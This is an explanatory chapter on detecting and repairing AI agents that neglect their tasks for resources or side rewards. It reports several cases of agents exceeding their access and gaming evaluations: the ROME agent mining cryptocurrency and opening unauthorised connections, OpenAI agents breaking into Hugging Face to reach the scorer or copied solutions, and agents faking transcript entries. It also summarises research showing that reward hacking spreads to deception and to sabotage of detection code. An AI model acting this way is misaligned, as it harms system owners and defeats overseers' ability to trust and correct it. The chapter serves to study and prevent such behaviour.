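### What to log

Four quantities would reveal most of the failures described so far:

- each reward signal that training used, scored separately
- resources used per completed job
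- idle stock, meaning resources that the agent holds but isn't using
- time from the start of a job to its completion, with unfinished jobs included

An agent in operation usually receives no rewards, so someone has to score a sample of its jobs with the reward signals used in training. Each signal needs its own score, because the total can rise while the task reward falls. Suppose the hospital robot's average delivery reward falls from 10 to 9.5 while its average top-up reward rises from 0.1 to 1.5. The total rises from 10.1 to 11, although one delivery in 20 now fails.

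Idle stock is easiest to measure in unit-hours. An agent that holds four computing units for ten hours, and keeps two of them busy for six, has used 12 of its 40 unit-hours and left 70% idle. Some idle stock is a sensible reserve when new units are slow to arrive, so the log should also record how long they take to arrive and any requests from other users that the system refused.

Slow drift is hard to see in single jobs. Suppose the computing agent took an average of 2 extra units per job during its trial, with a standard deviation of 0.8. If the amounts roughly follow a bell curve, an alarm set three standard deviations above the average, at 4.4 units, sounds by chance about once in 740 jobs. If the agent drifts to an average of 2.5, the alarm sounds only about once in 110 jobs, and each time it looks like an isolated case. The average of 100 jobs has a standard deviation of 0.08, so an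 alarm could instead sound whenever a batch of 100 averages more than 2.24 units. It would almost always catch the same drift in the first full batch, with a false alarm about once in 74,000 jobs. The single-job alarm is still worth keeping for sudden large grabs.

| What the log shows | Cause to suspect first | Another explanation to rule out |
|---|---|---|
| A side signal rises while the task signal stays flat or falls | The side reward pays better than the task | Recent jobs really need more of the rewarded activity |
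| The agent gathers about the same amount for every job, and no signal improves | The agent learned to value a means | A fixed setting in the software around the agent |
| Larger holdings go with better results, and other users wait longer | Extra resources help with the task | Important jobs get both more resources and more care |
| Resource use rises with no relation to any job | None of the three yet | An intruder, a faulty program or a billing error |

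### Mining during the training of ROME

The last pattern appeared during the training of ROME, an open-source language-model agent for programming and other work with tools. *Let It Flow* (2025) describes the incident. The agent was supposed to run its code inside sandboxes, which are environments isolated from other systems. Alibaba Cloud's firewall flagged a burst of policy violations by the training servers, including attempts to reach internal systems and traffic typical of cryptocurrency mining. The team's first warning came from these alerts, not from its training curves; a reward curve can reveal mining only if the mining changes the reward.

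The team first suspected a misconfigured network or an outside attacker, but the violations returned in several runs with no clear pattern in their timing. It then compared the firewall's timestamps with measurements from its own systems and step-by-step records of training episodes. The suspicious traffic consistently coincided with particular episodes in which the agent called tools and ran code, and the model's logs showed the agent starting the steps that led to the traffic. The team concluded that the agent had diverted GPUs from training to mining and, in another case, had opened an unauthorised connection to an outside machine.

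Such a match is weaker evidence if the agent runs code most of the time anyway. If it runs code 90% of the time, there is about a 35% chance that ten unrelated alerts would all occur while it is doing so. If the matching episodes cover only 5% of the time, coincidence is practically ruled out. The account doesn't give the number of alerts or the share of time the episodes covered, but it does report that the team could link the alerts to specific episodes.

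In response, the team searched the logs of its whole dataset and sorted the problems into three groups: safety and security, controllability, and trustworthiness. It assembled example scenarios for each group and built a system that planted hazards in ordinary tasks. In a code-editing task, for instance, changing a protected system file might look like a quick way to finish. The team then generated solutions that avoided the hazards and used these solutions in later training. The account gives no violation rates from before and after, so outsiders can't tell how well this worked.

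### What the ROME account leaves open

*Let It Flow* calls the agent's actions "instrumental side effects" of using tools under reinforcement learning. The term suggests that mining helped the agent get something else, but the paper's account includes no test of why the agent mined. The tasks didn't request or require mining. Coins have no obvious use in passing a software test, and mining takes computing power away from the task. This case therefore gives little support to the third cause, that extra resources help with the task.

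The first cause is unconfirmed because the account doesn't show whether mining raised reward. The team could compare the success rate of mining episodes with that of other attempts at the same tasks. If both rates are 30%, training reinforces mining after successes and discourages it after failures, and the two effects cancel out on average. If 45% of mining episodes succeed and only 30% of the other attempts do, training has been reinforcing mining or something that tends to occur with it.

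The agent may also never have chosen to mine. Its programming tasks drew on more than 20,000 software repositories, and the developers list malicious files and vulnerable dependencies among the ways to lead an agent astray. If the agent installed a package containing a hidden miner, it would still have started the steps that led to mining. The developers' description neither confirms this nor rules it out. Knowing which commands the agent ran and who owned the account that was to receive the coins would probably settle the question, but the developers report neither.

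The incident is therefore good evidence that resources can be lost during training without any sign in the reward, but weak evidence that the agent was pursuing them.

### What the Hugging Face agents were after

An incident in July 2026 left much more evidence of motive. During a cybersecurity evaluation, agents run by OpenAI broke into systems at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Fortune (2026) reported that month that the agents were looking for answers that would let them pass the test.

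METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, later reviewed about 1,300 transcripts that included the agents' written reasoning. In its *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), METR judged that the agents were mainly trying to understand the program that would score them. Many had tasks that were impossible to solve as instructed and had soon worked out the expected answers by other means. But they believed that the scorer would check their transcripts and reject answers obtained in the wrong way.

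An AI system labelled the motives of 100 agents that joined the attack in its busiest hour. An agent could have several.

| Motive | Agents out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Information about the scorer, or access to it | 97 |
| Solutions to the task, or records of other attempts | 89 |
| Shared infrastructure or credentials | 66 |
| An assignment from another agent | 25 |
| Helping other agents | 21 |

About 60 of the agents were labeled as mainly interested in the scorer, and about 30 as mainly interested in solutions or records of other attempts. METR had no time to check these labels carefully and found the two motives hard to tell apart. OpenAI's technical report, published the same day, emphasizes agents that "looked to cheat by finding the solutions online". Most of the agents showed an interest in both targets, so the labels are consistent with either reading.

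In either reading, the agents broke in to pass the assigned test, but that doesn't explain everything they did. Two-thirds of them were interested in infrastructure or credentials of general use, and METR found that agents often had no clear idea how the attack would help and hoped to find something useful. Some gave up their own chance of passing so that others could learn from the attempt, which an agent that cared only about its own score would not do. OpenAI thinks the cooperation began as a habit from training with an official tool for working with other agents, where cooperating was useful. So extra resources may have seemed to help with the task, and the agents may also have learned to value a means for its own sake.

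The agents were also wrong about the scorer. OpenAI's version never checked how they had obtained their answers, so the attack could not have improved their scores. One test for telling the causes apart is to score the runs with the real reward. Here it would show that the side activity earned nothing, which normally points to a learned means. But the agents' reasoning shows that a false belief about the reward can produce the same result, so a designer should also find out what the agent thinks will earn reward.

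OpenAI investigated how training had produced the behaviour, which METR's investigation did not cover, and found that training had sometimes rewarded similar shortcuts. In one task, an agent had to recreate a software library without seeing the original. It obtained the original, copied it exactly and received a positive reward. In one of the training runs behind the main model, agents probed systems outside their task more often as training went on.

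Impossible tasks also contributed. None of OpenAI's models had ever solved 198 of the evaluation's 898 tasks, and these made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed with one another. Agents were therefore about 47 times as likely to discuss an unsolved task as any other. This agrees with the effect of blocked routes in *Instrumental Choices*.

### The repair sequence

When a log or an alert indicates that an agent may be neglecting its task for resources or side rewards, repair takes six steps.

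1. Stop the run, including any helpers the agent has started, and hand its unfinished jobs to a person or another system. Save the logs and the exact model, instructions and settings.
2. Reproduce the behaviour in an isolated copy of the environment.
3. Test the three causes, and check whether the agent has a false belief about its reward.
4. Remove or correct the signal that pays for the behaviour, or fix the environment that encourages it.
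5. Retrain the agent, starting from a version saved before the behaviour appeared.
6. Retest it under changed conditions, then return it to work with a tight quota.

People tend to put off the first step. On 27 June, a monitoring tool alerted OpenAI to suspicious activity, which staff traced to agents in an evaluation. On-call staff advised that there was no need to stop the run. A week later, the agents' activity overloaded an internal service, and OpenAI took the service offline and repaired it. Evaluations resumed on 7 July, and the agents broke into Hugging Face four days later. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes several such signs that OpenAI missed or did not act on.

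OpenAI now expects responders to pause the activity if they can't establish within 30 minutes that an urgent alert is false. It also says that its current system for monitoring models' written reasoning would have alerted staff more than a day before the break-in. That judgement was made in hindsight about a known case, so it gives little idea of how well the system would detect something new.

The records also have to be kept where the agent can't alter them. METR found that about 7% of the transcripts it reviewed contained entries that agents had faked, all of them apparently small experiments. OpenAI reports that none of the attempts it observed altered the logs that its graders and monitors use. ROME's developers could rely on the firewall's records because they came from outside the agent's environment.

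Containing an agent can make it harder to study. OpenAI deactivated and encrypted the main model in the Hugging Face incident and restricted access to it, so METR could read its transcripts but not run new experiments on it. A developer with a less dangerous agent should keep a working copy in isolation. Reproducing a rare behaviour may take many runs. If it occurs in one run in 50, the developer needs 149 runs for a 95% chance of seeing it at least once. Starting from a point saved shortly before the behaviour can make it more frequent, and if it then occurs in one run in five, 14 runs give the same chance.

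For the third step, METR has proposed questions for investigators to answer after any such incident. According to The Decoder, these include whether specific training runs reinforced the behaviour and whether the developer's planned fixes would address its cause. OpenAI's audit of the goblins is a good example of how to trace a habit to one reward signal.

### Changing what failure costs

The fourth step may require changing how training or evaluation scores failure. Brad Knox, who also led the study of driving rewards, analysed the July test with two co-authors, according to Financiarul's *Agenții OpenAI ar fi atacat Hugging Face*, a Romanian summary of a Fortune article. An agent that couldn't solve its task got the same failing mark whether it admitted this or was caught cheating. Knox thinks this probably contributed to the agents' behaviour.

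Suppose a pass is worth 1 and any failure 0. An agent that can't solve the task honestly, and has a probability p of cheating successfully, gains p on average by trying. Any chance at all is then worth taking. If getting caught costs c and an honest report of failure earns h, cheating pays only when

p > (h + c) / (1 + c)

With c at 1 and h at 0, the agent needs a more than 50% chance of success. Raising h, the reward for an honest report, to 0.2 moves this threshold to 60%, and also raising c, the penalty, to 4 moves it to 84%. The reward has to stay small, or the agent may report hard tasks as blocked without much effort. A large penalty requires an accurate detector, because it also falls on honest work that the detector flags by mistake.

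Leaving at least one monitor out of the reward is safer. An agent that loses reward whenever a monitor flags it may learn to avoid the flag instead of stopping the behaviour, and flags would become less frequent in either case.

Fixing the reward doesn't remove a habit that training has already produced. Once the hospital robot's designers stop rewarding top-ups, a needless one reduces its return so little that further training only weakly discourages it, so it helps to go back to an earlier version. Developers also need to remove the affected runs from any examples they reuse, since a later model can learn the habit from them, as GPT-5.5 may have done with goblins. OpenAI now plans stricter filtering of model-generated training data for this reason.

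Changing an agent's instructions can reduce the behaviour quickly without repairing the agent. In preliminary experiments after the July incident, OpenAI gave its model the instructions and surrounding software of its Codex product. The model's tendency to break into systems outside its task was then less than 1% of what it had been under the lighter instructions used in research. The model had not changed, so it could behave as before in a setting without the Codex instructions. The retest should therefore include runs with and without the protective instructions.

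The number of runs needed in the retest depends on how often the agent hoarded before the repair. If it hoarded in 5% of runs before and in none of 100 runs after, the chance of seeing that result without any improvement is about 0.6%. The repair has probably helped, although the true rate could still be as high as 3%.

### When a small capture spreads

A developer might reasonably ignore the robot's needless top-up, which wastes four steps. In language models, even small captures are worth repairing, mainly because there is evidence that a model rewarded for one kind of cheating can begin to misbehave in other ways. MacDiarmid, Wright and colleagues (2025) at Anthropic studied this in *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL*.

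The researchers started with a pretrained language model and told it about some ways to cheat on programming tasks, either through specially written training documents or in its instructions. They then trained it with reinforcement learning on coding tasks from Anthropic's real training, choosing ones where these cheats worked. As expected, the model learned to cheat. At about the same time, its scores rose on tests for other kinds of misconduct that nobody had trained it to commit.

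When the researchers asked the model about its goals, roughly half of its responses contained reasoning about how to appear well behaved while hiding other aims. When they asked it to work on code for detecting reward hacking, it tried to sabotage the work in 12% of attempts. Ordinary safety training with chat-style prompts made it behave well in conversations, but it still misbehaved in some agentic tasks. A developer who retested it only in conversation would have thought the repair had worked.

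Several features of the study were artificial. The researchers supplied the knowledge of how to cheat and chose tasks they knew were vulnerable, so the study does not show how often a model would discover such cheats unaided. The cheats were also blatant, making tests report success without a working solution. The researchers let training keep rewarding them, whereas a developer who noticed the problem early would have interrupted the training. Some of the misconduct also appeared in situations the researchers had built to provoke it.

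Later work supports the basic result. In *Shallow Beliefs* (2026), misalignment scores rose clearly when models began to reward hack, but not in models that never learned to do so. This is a correlation across training runs, so other differences between the runs could contribute to it. Financiarul describes an Anthropic test in which a model that had repeatedly earned reward through known loopholes became more willing to break rules in new simulations. In one cybersecurity exercise, it attacked systems outside its assignment to get the right answers.

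It is unclear whether hoarding would spread in the same way. A plausible explanation for the Anthropic result is that the model understood from its earlier training that it was cheating, and learned to act like a system that cheats. A language model that takes another team's computing units against its instructions also understands that it is cheating, unlike a small maze-playing network that collects spare keys. Taking the units therefore seems more likely to spread than a model's habit of making one more search than it needs.

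### Inoculation prompting

If a model misbehaves more widely because it thinks it is cheating, telling it that the behaviour is allowed might prevent the spread. In inoculation prompting, which applies this idea, developers add a line to the training instructions that presents the exploit as acceptable in this setting, then leave the line out after training. For the computing agent, the line might be "In this exercise, you may take as many units as you like."

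MacDiarmid and colleagues found that adding a single line reduced the final level of misalignment by 75% to 90%, even though the model cheated on more than 99% of its training attempts. *Shallow Beliefs* reports a similar effect. Models trained with inoculation prompts learned to hack, but their misalignment scores were very close to those of models that never learned to hack.

Inoculation limits the spread of misconduct but doesn't remove the original fault. A model trained this way can still cheat and has had a lot of practice. The computing agent would still learn to take too many units if its reward favoured doing so, so the developer would have to correct the reward. Someone also has to anticipate the exploit, or at least describe that kind of behaviour well enough for the added line to cover it.

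How the method works is also disputed. A model that always sees the same line when it earns reward for cheating may learn to cheat only when that line is present. Its behaviour would then look good whenever the line was absent, whatever the line said. In a February 2026 post cited by *Conditional misalignment* (2026), Maxime Riché and a co-author argue that such conditioning confounds the results of inoculation experiments. A useful control would be to train another model with an irrelevant line of the same length. If its misalignment fell by as much, permission to cheat would not be the explanation.

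*Conditional misalignment* raises the more practical objection that common interventions can hide misalignment, so that it appears only when something in the context triggers it. If the computing agent is trained with the line about taking as many units as it likes, it might behave well in every ordinary test but misbehave when a user writes that a project has no budget limit. A developer can check for this by retesting the agent with the original line, paraphrases of it, and ordinary requests that happen to resemble it.

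*Shallow Beliefs* also tested whether training documents could replace the added line. The researchers trained a model on documents presenting reward hacking as compatible with good behaviour. The model then expressed this belief much more often than the original model, even when the researchers argued against it, and judged its own hacking more favourably. But the training did not inoculate the model against misalignment from reward hacking. A model's answers about whether an exploit is acceptable are therefore a poor guide to whether the misconduct will spread, so the retest has to measure what the model does.
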